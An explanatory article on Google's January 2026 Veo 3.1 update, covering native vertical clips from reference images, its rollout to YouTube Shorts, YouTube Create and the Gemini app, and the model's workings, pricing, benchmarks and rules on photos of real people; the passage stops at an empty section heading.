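# Veo 3.1 vertical video in YouTube Shorts, YouTube Create and Gemini (January 2026)

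## What Google released in January 2026

Veo is a family of video generation models from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. A user types a description of a scene, known as a prompt, and the model produces a short clip to match. Veo 3.1 makes eight-second clips with sound, according to Google's developer guide, *Generate videos with Veo 3.1 in Gemini API*. The user can also add up to three pictures, such as a person, a product and a room, and the model builds the clip around them. Google calls these pictures reference images, or ingredients, and calls the function Ingredients to Video.

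On 13 January 2026, Google updated this function so it could produce vertical clips for phone screens, and began adding it to YouTube's tools for making short videos.

YouTube Shorts is YouTube's feed of short vertical videos, and the YouTube app includes the tools for making them. YouTube Create is a separate mobile app for editing video. Its features include transitions, automatic captions, noise removal and royalty-free music, according to PPC Land, a trade publication on digital advertising. It also has an AI feature that turns raw footage into a first draft. The Gemini app is Google's general AI assistant for phone and web, and it can generate video.

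Google also brought the update to four other products, mostly for professional users: Flow, its AI filmmaking tool; Google Vids, the video maker in its Workspace office suite; the Gemini API, which lets developers call Google's models from their own programs; and Vertex AI, the equivalent service for business customers.

A 9:16 picture is nine units wide for every sixteen high, roughly the shape of a phone held upright. A television picture is 16:9, so making an upright clip from a wide one means cutting away the sides. The largest upright strip that fits inside a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels is about 608 by 1,080, or 32% of the picture. To fill a full-HD phone screen, editing software then has to enlarge that strip by a factor of almost 1.8 in each direction, which softens the image. Native vertical video avoids this because the model generates the whole frame upright.

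### The three parts of the announcement

In *Veo 3.1 Ingredients to Video*, Google DeepMind announced better results from reference images, native vertical output for Ingredients to Video, and upscaling to 1080p and 4K (Wong, 2026).

Wong wrote that with reference images, even a short prompt would now give a dynamic clip with richer dialogue and storytelling. Wong also claimed better consistency. In generated video, a face or a wallpaper pattern can change between shots, a fault known as drift, which spoils any story that needs more than one clip. Wong promised that characters would look the same when the setting changes, that creators could reuse objects, backgrounds and textures across scenes, and that the model would blend unrelated elements into one coherent shot. Wong gave no measurements for any of this, such as how often a likeness held before and after the update. The claim that character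 consistency is "better than ever" therefore rests on the company's word and the sample clips it chose to publish.

Vertical output is easier to check, since a clip is either vertical or not. Wong wrote that Ingredients to Video supported 9:16 for the first time, "without cropping or quality loss". In a companion post for developers, *Enhanced Veo 3.1 capabilities are now available in the Gemini API*, Fortin (2026) confirmed that the model generates a full vertical frame instead of cropping a landscape one. Fortin also promised faster results and better composition, again without figures.

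Upscaling raises the resolution of a finished clip. A landscape picture at 1080p has 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, and a 4K picture has about four times as many. Wong recommended 1080p for editing and 4K for high-end productions and large screens. Only 4K was a new resolution, and Fortin called the 1080p option "improved". Google listed 4K and "more support for portrait videos in all resolutions" in that day's Gemini API release notes.

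In a footnote to the announcement, Wong limited upscaling to Flow, the Gemini API and Vertex AI. People making clips inside YouTube therefore got vertical video and reference images, but not 4K. PPC Land described clips from Shorts and YouTube Create as standard definition. A quick reader could miss this limit because, near the top of the announcement, Wong also named YouTube, Google Vids and the Gemini app among the places where "these updates" were launching.

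The table is based on Wong's list and footnote. The information on the vertical format in the two YouTube products comes from PPC Land's account of YouTube's announcement.

| Product | Improved Ingredients to Video | Native vertical output | Upscaling to 1080p and 4K |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube Shorts | Yes, new to the product | Yes | No |
| YouTube Create | Yes, new to the product | Yes | No |
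| Gemini app | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google Vids | Yes | Yes | No |
| Flow | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini API | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vertex AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some products marked "yes" did not have the feature for every user that day. Wong said it was available in the Gemini app "starting today" but still "rolling out" to Flow, Google Vids and the two developer services. Fortin, however, told developers they could use it immediately. YouTube limited access to its own tools by country, language and type of phone.

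### What was new and what was not

Google had introduced Veo 3.1 three months earlier, on 15 October 2025. In *Introducing Veo 3.1 and advanced capabilities in Flow*, Gallegos and Iljic (2025) presented it as a successor to Veo 3 with richer sound and closer adherence to the prompt. They listed Ingredients to Video as an existing Flow function, which the October release gave sound for the first time.

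The limit of three reference images also predates January 2026. *Introducing Veo 3.1 and new creative capabilities in the Gemini API* (Fortin, Cobo and Vernade, 2025), published on the day of the October release, announced that developers could supply up to three images of a character, object or scene. Google's *Use "Ingredients to Video" from Veo 3.1 to create clips from images* (2025), dated 18 November, extended the function to office users in Google Vids, with the same three images and the same eight seconds. In one of its examples, a woman holds a mug, and the clip then cuts to the company's branded packaging, which the model copies from a supplied picture. *Gemini Drops*, Google's running list of updates, shows that the Gemini app had also gained multiple reference images before January.

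Google had already given developers vertical video in September 2025, when it added a 9:16 setting and 1080p output to Veo 3 and Veo 3 Fast, a quicker variant. Rahul M (2025) covered the change on 12 September in *Google Veo 3 Can Now Generate Vertical Videos, Pricing Slashed*. Using the 9:16 setting took one line of code. In Google's sample program, the developer writes a text prompt about a golden retriever in a field of sunflowers, sets the shape to 9:16 and the resolution to 720p, and waits for the file.

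YouTube users could already generate clips inside Shorts. In September 2025, YouTube had introduced a custom version of Veo 3 Fast there, which turned a typed idea into a 480p clip with sound (YouTube, 2025). That release fulfilled YouTube's July 2025 promise to bring Veo 3 to Shorts, although PPC Land credited the January update with doing so.

In the autumn of 2025, developers could generate a vertical clip from a text prompt, or use several reference images to preserve a particular face or product in a clip. Ingredients to Video, the feature that uses reference images, could not produce vertical clips, so users had to crop a landscape clip if they wanted one for a phone. The January update added vertical output. Google was also adding Ingredients to Video to the YouTube app, where many users would publish the result. Until then they had needed the Gemini app, Flow, Google Vids or some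 programming to use it. PPC Land quoted a YouTube employee's example of combining a photo of yourself, an object and a background in one clip.

For office users, the change was mainly in format. Google's *Ingredients to Video in Veo 3.1 now supports portrait-sized clips* (2026) recommended vertical clips to companies that want to share pictures of their office, products or staff on social channels. In the Gemini app, according to Google's list of updates, a clip generated from a vertical photo would now stay vertical automatically. Google's monthly summary for users of the assistant, *Find out what’s new in the Gemini app in January's Gemini Drop* (2026), mentioned the livelier results from reference photos but not the vertical format.

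In June 2026, Google announced that it would shut down Veo 2 and Veo 3 in the Gemini API on 30 June, and it directed developers to Veo 3.1. On 30 June it also released a preview of Gemini Omni Flash in the API. This model is part of a newer family that both generates and edits video. The full release followed on 27 August, with its own upscaling to 1080p and 4K. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1* product page was still online, with Veo listed among the company's "specialized models" and Gemini Omni listed separately.

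### How the press read it

Technology reporters tended to lead with the vertical format. Android Authority's *Google updates Veo so videos finally fit phone screens* (2026) called it the biggest feature and said Google was "finally catching up", given the popularity of Shorts, Reels and TikTok. The article gets the history slightly wrong by introducing Veo 3.1 itself as new and by saying vertical video had always been a challenge with Veo, without mentioning the vertical setting that developers had used since September. The complaint had some basis, though, because that setting was of little help to creators who work in an app and don't write code. Android Authority also reported that Ingredients to Video now makes vertical clips by default. In the Gemini API, at least, Veo 3.1 defaults to landscape, and developers have to request portrait.

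eWeek's *Google’s Veo 3.1 Can Turn Your Photos Into Viral-Ready Videos* (2026) similarly called vertical video "perhaps the most practical addition" for people who post on social media. It named TikTok, where Wong had written only of YouTube Shorts "or other platforms". eWeek went further than its source on drift, saying Google claimed to have solved much of the problem when Wong had claimed only an improvement. Social Media Today was more reserved, calling vertical output a potentially valuable addition but saying that a good idea for a video matters at least as much as the means to make it.

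Other coverage considered the videos people would make with the update. In *Google Veo 3.1 Updates Promise Even More Realistic AI-Generated Video*, the photography site PetaPixel found the technology very impressive but disliked where it was heading. It argued that better generators make it easier for large corporations to justify cutting people out of their marketing, and it expected the coming Super Bowl's ad breaks to be full of "soulless AI slop". The Decoder's *Google Deepmind updates Veo 3.1 with reference image function* said the update would probably mean still more AI-generated content flooding YouTube, especially Shorts.

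News outlets varied in how accurately they reported the limits on upscaling. Neowin's *Google rolls out big upgrades to AI video generator, Veo* correctly reported that only Flow and the developer services received all three changes. eWeek noted the restriction for 4K, but Google had also applied it to 1080p upscaling. The Decoder listed the higher resolutions and all the products, including YouTube, without mentioning any restriction.

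Android Authority, eWeek, PetaPixel, The Decoder and Neowin reported no tests of their own and relied on Google's posts and sample clips. Their agreement that characters had become more consistent is therefore not independent evidence for Wong's claim. Their judgement of the vertical format is more reliable, because it depends on how people watch short videos and hardly at all on how well the model performs.

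In Google's announcement, Wong did not describe how the model turns three still pictures and a sentence into eight seconds of video with sound, or where the likeness tends to break down. Creators would also want to know who can use the tool, in which countries and at what price, and why Google put it inside its short-video service. The Decoder's prediction raises the question of whether viewers scrolling through Shorts can tell that a clip came from Veo. YouTube's visible AI label, Google's hidden watermark and the signed metadata in the file are meant to help, but each could fail in its own way, particularly once someone downloads the clip and posts it on another platform. Tests are needed to establish how often they fail, and laws increasingly define what platforms owe viewers.

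## How Veo 3.1 turns reference images into a vertical clip

In its developer guide, Google demonstrates Ingredients to Video with three pictures: a dark-haired woman, a dress of pink feathers and a pair of heart-shaped sunglasses. The prompt describes the woman wearing the dress and sunglasses and walking through a shallow lagoon while the camera slowly pulls back. None of the pictures contains a lagoon or shows the woman in that dress, so Veo has to generate both, along with the movement and the sound. The result is a single eight-second file with 192 frames, at 24 frames per second, and the woman should look like the same person in all of them.

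Veo 3.1 generates the clip on Google's servers. A developer's program sends the pictures and the prompt, then checks every few seconds whether the clip is ready. Google says the wait ranges from 11 seconds to six minutes and is longest at busy times.

### Reference images and first frames

Veo also has a separate function that animates a picture, using it as the first frame of the clip. In Google's example, the clip opens on an image of tiny surfers riding waves in a stone bathroom sink, and then the water starts to move. A reference image instead contains something Veo should keep recognisable, and the image itself need not appear as a frame.

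Suppose a potter photographs a mug on a workbench. If she supplies the photo as a first frame, the clip opens on that exact image. If she supplies it as a reference image, she can choose any scene but gives up control over the opening shot. The mug can then appear five seconds into the clip, on a café table and seen from the other side. In both cases, Veo generates whatever the photo doesn't show, such as the back of the mug.

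Developers enter the two kinds of picture in separate fields. They can provide a first and a last frame, and Veo fills in the action between them. In Google's example, the first frame shows a ginger cat driving a red convertible along the French Riviera, and the last shows the car going off a cliff.

Google's advice on how to use the three reference slots is inconsistent. In one passage of the guide, Google asks for up to three images of "a single person, character, or product", but the guide's examples combine a woman with a dress and sunglasses, and an anglerfish with a princess costume. Three views of one face give the model more information about it than one view does, but they leave no slot for the product or the room.

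### From noise to picture and sound

Google's *Veo*, a technical report on Veo 3, outlines how the model generates a clip. The outline probably applies to Veo 3.1 too. *Veo 3.1 Lite* (2026), Google DeepMind's summary sheet for a cheaper variant, states that the variant builds on Veo 3 and refers readers to Veo 3's documentation for the architecture.

Veo is a latent diffusion model. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it bit by bit. A latent one does this on a compressed version of the video.

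Compression comes first because raw video contains so much data. An upright frame of 720 by 1,280 pixels has 921,600 pixels, each with three colour values, so 192 frames contain about 531 million numbers. Veo reduces this with an autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. One network compresses the video into a much smaller set of numbers, called latents, and the other rebuilds the video from them. Google has not published Veo's compression ratio, but open video models commonly shrink each side of the frame by a factor of eight and the number of frames by a factor of four, and store 16 numbers at each remaining position. At those settings, the clip would shrink to about 11 million numbers, one forty-eighth of the original. Veo has a second autoencoder for sound.

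In training, engineers take the latents of a real clip, mix in random noise and have a network estimate what they added. Google's report links to the 2020 paper by Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel that set out the standard form of this method:

z_t = √ᾱ_t · z_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

z_0 stands for the clean latents, ε for the noise and z_t for the mixture at noise level t. The factor ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1, where the clip is almost intact, to nearly 0, where it is almost pure noise. The network estimates the noise from the mixture, the noise level and a text caption, and training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and the true ε. Because the caption helps predict what lies under the noise, the network learns which words go with which pictures and sounds. Google used several of its Gemini models to write captions at different levels of detail, which may help Veo handle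 both short and detailed prompts.

To generate a clip, the system starts with pure noise and the user's prompt. The network, a transformer, estimates the noise, the system removes some of it, and the cycle repeats. In diffusion models generally, the early rounds determine the broad layout and the later ones add texture. Veo processes the picture and sound latents together, so the network can match a slamming door to its bang as it generates both. At the end, the two decoders turn the latents into frames and a soundtrack.

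Because the starting noise is random, the same pictures and prompt give a different clip each time. Developers can fix the noise by setting a number called a seed, but Google warns that this only slightly improves repeatability. A creator who wants to change one gesture therefore can't count on the rest of the clip staying the same when they run the prompt again.

### How a picture can steer the process

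Google's report explains how Veo generates video from text but not how reference images enter the process. Fortin writes of the January update that the model "intelligently synthesizes your inputs", without explaining how. Researchers who build open models have published several methods for using reference images, and Veo may use one or more of them.

The oldest approach is to retrain the model briefly on a few pictures of one subject. It can capture a likeness well, but each new subject requires extra computing and a separate set of adjustments that the operator has to store. That would suit a film studio better than a phone app that has to respond within minutes.

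Newer systems supply the picture while the clip is forming. In one design, the autoencoder compresses the reference image just as it compresses video, and the system places the resulting latents next to the noisy latents of the clip. The transformer's attention mechanism lets each part of the input draw on every other part, so the patch that will become the woman's cheek in frame 100 can draw on the cheek in the photo. The reference latents stay free of noise, and the decoder never turns them into a frame. When the picture is used as the first frame instead, its latents take the opening position in the clip, so the video has to begin with that picture.

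Another design passes the picture through an image-recognition network, which reduces it to a short list of numbers that the video model uses alongside the text prompt. These numbers can capture that the subject is a woman with dark hair and a narrow face, but they tend to lose fine detail such as the print on a fabric. Some systems use both designs, taking the picture's general content from this one and its fine detail from the other.

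A well-known problem in training such a system is that the model can learn to copy the reference image, including its pose and lighting, if the image comes from the same clip the model must reproduce. Users then get a face that closely resembles the photo but hardly turns or changes expression. One remedy is to take the reference from a different clip of the same person, so that copying no longer works and the model has to learn which features stay the same across clips.

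Using several subjects is harder still, because the model has to match each picture to its role in the scene. If it mixes them up, the feathers from the dress may end up on the sunglasses. Google's lagoon prompt reduces that risk by also describing all three pictures in words, down to the "layers of pink and fuchsia feathers". Creators can do the same, even though the descriptions may seem redundant.

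### What native vertical output changes

The loss from cropping matters most at Veo's default resolution of 720p, where a landscape frame has only 1,280 by 720 pixels. Cropping it to vertical leaves a strip of 405 by 720, or 291,600 pixels. A full vertical frame of 720 by 1,280 has 921,600, so more than two-thirds of the final pixels come from enlarging the strip. With native vertical output, the model generates all 921,600 pixels.

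The crop also spoils the composition. In a landscape shot of two people talking, the model may place one at each side, so a vertical crop, which keeps less than a third of the frame's width, shows only one speaker or the gap between them. A model that generates a vertical frame can place them closer together or one behind the other. Google did not report how much of Veo's training footage was vertical, so it is hard to judge from its documents whether the model composes vertical shots as well as landscape ones.

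Scenario, a service that offers Veo to its customers, warns that the model may still crop an input image whose shape doesn't match the chosen video format. A wide photo used as the first frame of a vertical clip could lose its sides before generation starts. Cropping should affect a reference image less, because Veo redraws the subject in a new frame and doesn't have to fill the frame with the photo.

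### What upscaling can and cannot restore

If Veo starts from a vertical 720p clip, upscaling to 1080p multiplies each side by 1.5 and the number of pixels by 2.25. Upscaling to 4K multiplies each side by three and the number of pixels by nine. Simple software creates the extra pixels by averaging neighbouring ones, which enlarges the picture without adding detail. AI upscalers learn from pairs of low- and high-resolution images to add likely detail, such as strands in a blur of hair.

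Upscaling can sharpen edges, clean up noise and give skin or cloth a convincing texture, but it can't recover information that the smaller clip never contained. If the lettering on a product is unreadable at 720p, an upscaler can only estimate what the letters were, and it may produce sharp but meaningless text. Higher resolution also doesn't fix a hand with six fingers or a face that changes halfway through the clip, and these faults are easier to see on a large screen.

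Google has given conflicting accounts of whether Veo 3.1 upscales its video. Wong called the January feature "state-of-the-art upscaling", while Google's developer guide says that Veo 3.1 can "directly generate" 720p, 1080p or 4K video. The guide may be loosely worded, because a developer who requests 4K receives a 4K file either way. The difference matters to buyers because an upscaler adds detail after the model has generated the scene, whereas direct generation produces that detail as part of the scene.

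### Settings and prices for developers

The Gemini API offers three versions of Veo 3.1: Standard, the quicker Fast and the cheaper Lite. Google launched Lite on 31 March 2026. The next table gives the settings for Standard and Fast listed in Google's guide in July 2026.

| Setting | With reference images | From text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 8 seconds only | 4, 6 or 8 seconds |
| Shape | 16:9 (default) or 9:16 | 16:9 (default) or 9:16 |
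| Resolution | 720p (default), 1080p or 4K | 720p (default), 1080p or 4K; the higher two at 8 seconds only |
| Frame rate | 24 per second | 24 per second |
| Sound | Always on | Always on |
| People | Adults only | All ages, but adults only in the EU, UK, Switzerland, the Middle East and North Africa |
| Clips per request | 1 | 1 |

The rule on people particularly affects families, because a developer can request a scene with children from text in most countries, but not from reference images anywhere. Prompts can be up to 1,024 tokens (word fragments) long, which is several hundred words of English. Google fully supports only English and has not evaluated other languages. It deletes finished clips from its servers after two days.

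Business customers have slightly different limits. In December 2026, the cloud specifications for Google DeepMind's Standard model allowed up to four clips per prompt and gave a retirement date of 4 May 2027 "or later". They listed 4K for Standard but not for Fast, although the Gemini API sold 4K with both. Google's documents conflict on whether Lite accepts reference images, so developers should test this before building a product on it.

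Google charges for the API by the second and offers no free tier for Veo. The prices below are from August 2026, and the cost of an eight-second clip is in brackets.

| Version | 720p | 1080p | 4K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $0.40 ($3.20) | $0.40 ($3.20) | $0.60 ($4.80) |
| Fast | $0.10 ($0.80) | $0.12 ($0.96) | $0.30 ($2.40) |
| Lite | $0.05 ($0.40) | $0.08 ($0.64) | Not available |

Google lists no surcharge for vertical video, but results vary from one run to the next, so a creator may pay for several clips to get one worth keeping. A creator who keeps one Standard clip in four pays $12.80 for each clip kept. Google doesn't charge for a clip blocked by its safety filters or an audio problem, but it charges full price for a clip that looks wrong.

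On 7 September 2025, The Decoder (2025) reported that Google had cut the price of Veo 3 with sound from $0.75 to $0.40 per second and Veo 3 Fast from $0.40 to $0.15. Veo 3.1 started at the same prices as Veo 3, according to Fortin and colleagues. The price of Fast has since fallen by a third, while Standard has stayed at $0.40.

### How good the clips are

Google's most detailed account of quality covers Veo 3, the predecessor of Veo 3.1. The *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) describes how human raters compared Veo 3's clips with clips that rival models made from the same prompts. The prompts came from MovieGenBench, a public set from Meta with 1,003 prompts for video and 527 for video with sound. The rivals included Meta's MovieGen, OpenAI's Sora, Runway Gen-3 and the Chinese models Kling 2.0, MiniMax and Wan 2.1. Google reported that Veo 3 came first for overall preference and for following the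 prompt, but did not state how many raters took part.

The company also compared Veo 3 with Runway Gen-4, Kling, Wan and MiniMax on image-to-video generation, in which the model animates a given picture. The test used 355 image-text pairs from VBench, a public benchmark. It measured how well Veo 3 could continue a scene, so it is of limited help in judging whether Veo 3.1 can reproduce a face in a new scene.

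In Google DeepMind's published comparison of Veo 3.1 Lite and Veo 3.1 Fast, Lite won 54.6% of the time on 1,000 text prompts and 47.2% on 646 prompts with an image. If each prompt counts as one independent comparison, chance could move an even result by about three points in the text test and four in the image test. Lite was therefore slightly better than Fast from text, but the image result was too close to show a difference. Lite costs developers half as much as Fast at 720p.

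Wizwand's index entry *Text-to-Video Generation on 40 motion-complex prompts (test)* compares models on prompts that call for difficult body movement, with scores from December 2025. Veo 3.1 scored 85.5 for human anatomy and Kling 2.5 Turbo 84.7. Veo also led on plausible posture, by 92.1 to 91, while Kling led on the amount of movement, by 70 to 67.5. Their video quality scores were almost identical, at 90.2 and 90.4, and far above the 72.7 of Wan-5B, a small open model. With only 40 prompts, the gaps between Veo and Kling are too small to establish a winner. The test also used text prompts without reference images and predates the January update.

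None of these comparisons tests Wong's claim about consistency in the updated Ingredients to Video. To test it, researchers could generate several scenes from each of many photos of people and products, then measure the likeness in every frame. They often measure likeness by having an image-recognition network turn the reference and each frame into lists of numbers, then calculating how similar the lists are. They also need to score movement, because a model could earn a high likeness score by pasting in the photo and barely animating it. Google's demonstrations used reference pictures from its own image generator, Nano Banana. Real photos would make a harder test, because people notice small errors in a friend's face that they could miss in an unfamiliar one, such as that of the woman in the lagoon.

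Google no longer recommends Veo 3.1 first. As of September 2026, Google's *Video generation in the Gemini API* told developers to use Gemini Omni Flash by default, citing "superior video coherence" and character consistency among its strengths, but gave no scores. It suggested Veo for extending scenes, setting the last frame and older software, although Google's release notes show that Omni Flash had gained the first two abilities on 27 August. A later version of Omni Flash, from 5 November, accepts up to six reference images and makes clips of up to 15 seconds, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. It is harder to tell how Veo compares with other companies' current models, because the comparisons with Kling and the rest involve versions from 2025.

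### Typical failures

Google wrote in the Veo 3 model card that keeping complex scenes fully consistent "remains a challenge", especially with complex motion, and it refers readers to the same card for the limitations of Veo 3.1 Lite. In its technical report, Google also said that Veo 3 was poor at generating text and prone to small hallucinations that made its videos look clearly fake. The weakness with text is awkward for a small business, because the name on the packet is often the part of the picture that has to be right.

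The technical report also describes a bias towards cinematic footage, with frequent cuts and dramatic camera angles. Google gave this as a reason the model was ill suited to realistic coercive videos, but it is also a problem for anyone who wants a plain, steady shot that passes for a phone recording. A face can also change at each cut. Creators can ask for a single continuous shot in the prompt, though Google doesn't promise that they will get one.

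When a prompt doesn't specify race, Veo 3 tends to generate people with lighter skin. A reference photo should determine how the main character looks, but it doesn't affect how people in the background look.

Google found that Veo 3 could turn a still image into "quite good" deepfakes (fake footage of a real person), but that it gave users much less control than specialised tools, particularly over speech. For example, the face may be convincing, but a line may be spoken with the wrong emphasis.

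Longer stories add to these problems. Veo can extend a clip by generating a continuation from its final second. Scenario gives the limit as 20 extensions of seven seconds each, which would bring an eight-second clip to almost two and a half minutes. But extension works only at 720p, and Google warns that a voice does not carry over well unless it is present in that final second. Characters who have left the shot are similarly difficult to continue, because the final second contains no picture of them.

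The alternative is to make separate clips from the same reference images and edit them together. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness*, that a generator alone does not organise the decisions this requires. Someone has to carry the references from scene to scene, inspect each take and make sure that an edit preserves what was already correct. The survey covers AI agents that take over this work as they plan and assemble whole videos, but a person using Veo on a phone has to do it by eye, comparing each new clip with the last.

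## How creators get the feature in Shorts, YouTube Create and Gemini

From January 2026, people could make vertical clips from their own pictures in three consumer apps. YouTube offered the tool free in Shorts and YouTube Create, but creators in the European Union could not use it in either. Those creators could use the Gemini app, where the cheaper of the two plans that then included video cost about $20 a month.

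### Shorts

YouTube announced the Shorts version on its community forum. According to PPC Land's report on the post, creators tap the Create button, open the media gallery and tap "Create video". They can then add up to three images, and YouTube generates a vertical clip. They can also reach the tool from the top right corner of the screen.

In May 2026, YouTube's help page for the AI tools in Shorts, *Create content for Shorts using AI-generated features*, did not include these steps or mention Ingredients to Video, so someone relying on it could easily miss that Shorts accepts three pictures at once. The page did explain how to make a clip from text. The creator describes a scene, picks a style, chooses one of the still images that YouTube generates and taps "Create video" to animate it. The page also covered Photo to video, which animates a single photo from the phone using a suggested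 prompt that the creator can edit.

YouTube told creators in January that its AI tools for Shorts were available in "most countries". The help page listed 75 countries and territories, fewer than half the countries in the world. The list left out Norway, Switzerland and every EU member state. PPC Land wrote in January that YouTube had excluded the EU and the United Kingdom, and it linked the exclusion to regulation. YouTube gave no reason for leaving out the EU. By May, the UK was on YouTube's list, but creators there could not use Photo to video.

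Creators also have to set YouTube's language to English. Mexico and Brazil are on the list, but creators there who use the app in Spanish or Portuguese have to change the setting first.

The picture quality is harder to establish. In September 2025, YouTube launched a customised Veo 3 Fast model that makes 480p clips in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to its *Unpacking the magic of our new creative tools* (2025). In May 2026, YouTube still offered the model free for "certain AI-generative tools". It said the low resolution made clips arrive faster, and referred anyone who wanted 720p to products such as Flow.

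Google does not state whether the 480p limit applies to Ingredients to Video in Shorts. The feature uses a different model, Veo 3.1, and Wong ruled out only upscaling, so the clips could be 480p or 720p. PPC Land's term, "standard definition", would fit 480p. An upright 480p frame has less than half as many pixels as a 720p one, so fine detail such as the print on a label would be visibly less sharp. A creator who needs a sharper picture can make the clip in Flow and upload it, but paying for 4K would not help because YouTube accepted Shorts of at most 1080p in April 2026.

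YouTube also did not publish a daily limit, clip length or minimum age for Ingredients to Video in Shorts. Teenagers aged 13 to 17 can have YouTube channels, and the Shorts they upload are private by default, but YouTube did not say whether they could use this tool.

### YouTube Create

YouTube documents the tool much better for its editing app, YouTube Create. The creator taps "Generate video" in the editor's toolbar or on a banner on the home page, then types a description. Tapping "Add" opens the phone's gallery, where the creator can pick up to three reference images. The app then makes an eight-second clip, and tapping "Use Video" places it on the timeline with any other footage.

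When a creator uses text alone, the app first generates four still images and animates only the one the creator selects, so the creator can reject a bad composition before waiting for the video. YouTube's instructions for Ingredients to Video include no such preview. For text prompts, the app also offers 11 visual styles and several kinds of lighting. These prompts can be up to 900 characters long and can describe the sound the creator wants.

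YouTube limited video generation in YouTube Create to Australia, Canada, India, New Zealand and the United States, and the list was the same in January and May. British creators could use AI tools in Shorts but could not generate video in YouTube Create. YouTube described its AI features as experimental and open to "a limited number of creators", even in the five countries. Prompts had to be in English.

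Ingredients to Video came to YouTube Create on Android first. YouTube had released the app for iPhones on 15 December 2025, according to PPC Land, but in January it still hoped to add the feature there "in coming months". By May, the help page referred to "mobile devices", which suggests that iPhone users had the feature too.

The app can export a finished project at 720p or 1080p, but choosing 1080p only enlarges a generated clip that has a lower resolution, so the setting can make the quality seem higher than it is. The app exports everything at 30 frames per second. If its clips have the 24 frames per second that Veo produces for developers, it has to add six frames to every second.

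### The Gemini app

In March 2026, Google required a Google AI Pro or AI Ultra subscription to generate video with a personal account, and users had to be at least 18. People with a work or school account needed a qualifying Workspace licence. On a computer, the user clicked "Video" below the text box, wrote a prompt, added images and submitted the request. The eight-second clip took one to two minutes to generate and had sound if the user asked for it.

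Google's instructions didn't mention a setting for vertical video, so the simplest way to make a clip for Shorts was to upload photos taken with the phone upright.

Gemini's daily limit on video clips depended on the user's plan. In September 2025, Android Central's *Google breaks down Gemini’s daily limits for prompts and image creation* reported three videos a day for AI Pro, at about $20 a month, and five for AI Ultra, at $250. Google listed the same numbers in April 2026, so they probably applied in January too. By April, subscribers to the cheaper AI Plus plan could make two a day, and people without a plan could make none. Plus and Pro subscribers got the faster version of Veo 3.1, and Ultra subscribers got the standard one.

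A Pro subscriber who used all three daily clips would have made about 90 a month at roughly 22 cents each, compared with the 80 cents a developer paid for a clip from the same version. A subscriber who made one clip a week would have paid about $5 for each. The daily limit is tight for creators who discard most of their clips, because on some days they would have nothing to publish.

On 17 May 2026, Google replaced the fixed limits for adults with an allowance based on how much computing each request uses. The allowance refreshes every five hours until the user reaches a weekly limit. Plus subscribers get twice the standard allowance and Pro subscribers four times. Ultra subscribers get five or 20 times as much as Pro, depending on the version of the plan. Video shares the allowance with chat and research. Google warns that video uses it up faster than ordinary chat, but doesn't say how many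 clips it covers.

Prices have changed too. In May, the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) listed Plus at $7.99 a month, Pro at $19.99 and Ultra at $100 or $200. In October, The News International's *Google Gemini access is changing* (2026) listed Plus at $4.99.

In April, Google sold Pro and Ultra in more than 130 countries and territories, including all 27 EU member states. The table compares the three routes, with the date of the information in each cell.

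| | Shorts | YouTube Create | Gemini app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 75 countries and territories, none in the EU (May 2026) | Australia, Canada, India, New Zealand, US (Jan and May 2026) | Pro and Ultra plans sold in over 130, including the whole EU (Apr 2026) |
| Language | YouTube set to English (May 2026) | Prompts in English (May 2026) | No rule stated (Mar 2026) |
| Device | Phone with the YouTube app (May 2026) | Android (Jan 2026); "mobile devices" (May 2026) | Phone or web (Jan 2026) |
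| Minimum age | Not stated (May 2026) | Not stated (May 2026) | 18 (Mar 2026) |
| Monthly cost | Free (Jan 2026) | Free (Jan 2026) | Plus $7.99, Pro $19.99, Ultra $100 or $200 (May 2026); Plus $4.99 (Oct 2026) |
| Clips | No limit stated (May 2026) | No limit stated (May 2026) | Plus 2, Pro 3, Ultra 5 a day (Apr 2026); computing allowance (since 17 May 2026) |
| Clip length | Not stated (May 2026) | 8 seconds (May 2026) | 8 seconds (Mar 2026) |
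| Resolution | Not stated; 480p for tools with Veo 3 Fast (May 2026) | Not stated (May 2026) | Not stated; no upscaling to 1080p or 4K (Jan 2026) |
| Sound | Not stated; yes for Veo 3 Fast (Sept 2025) | Yes for text prompts (May 2026) | Yes, on request (Mar 2026) |

### Blocked prompts and photos of real people

YouTube may block a prompt that breaks its Community Guidelines or "touches on" a sensitive topic. It doesn't list the topics, so creators find out by trying a prompt. It also holds creators responsible for whatever they publish, including clips made with its own tools, and asks them to check each clip before publishing it.

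YouTube's rule on real people is hard to reconcile with its advertising for the feature. According to the help page, the company designed its AI tools to help creators avoid "photorealistic images of identifiable people", because others could misuse them for deepfakes. Yet in January, a YouTube employee invited creators to "upload a photo of yourself" and see it come to life, which would produce a photorealistic video of an identifiable person if the tool works as promised.

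YouTube has not explained how the two fit together. The most likely explanation is that the safeguard is aimed at people the model would have to depict from a description, such as a politician named in the prompt, while YouTube trusts creators to have permission for the photos they upload. Its instructions for another tool, Make me move, support this reading. The tool animates a full-body photo of one person with a preset movement, such as a karate combination. YouTube tells creators to use photos of others "only with their permission", but it doesn't describe any check that the person agreed.

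The Gemini app has similar rules. Users must have the rights to any image they upload, respect other people's privacy, and not use the videos to deceive, harass or harm anyone. Google may remove a video when its systems detect a possible violation, and it can close the user's account. These rules give Google grounds to act against someone who animates a former partner's photo, but they don't stop that person from uploading it.

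In May 2026, YouTube introduced a stricter way for creators to appear in their own videos, using an avatar that copies their face and voice. According to PPC Land, a creator must be at least 18, own the channel and record a live selfie in the YouTube app or YouTube Create. While recording, they can't wear sunglasses, a mask or a hat, and nobody else may be visible or audible. Only that creator can generate videos with the avatar. YouTube deletes an avatar after three years without use. Creators can delete it sooner, but videos already published with it stay online unless they remove them separately.

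Making a live recording of someone else is much harder than finding a photo of them, but the recording protects people only if creators have to use it. On its product page in June 2026, Google called avatars "completely optional" and told Gemini users they could continue to upload photos. Google was more cautious about speech. *Introducing Gemini Omni* said that people could use their own voice through an avatar, but that Google was holding back tools for changing the speech in existing videos while it tested them.

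### What a person shown without consent can do

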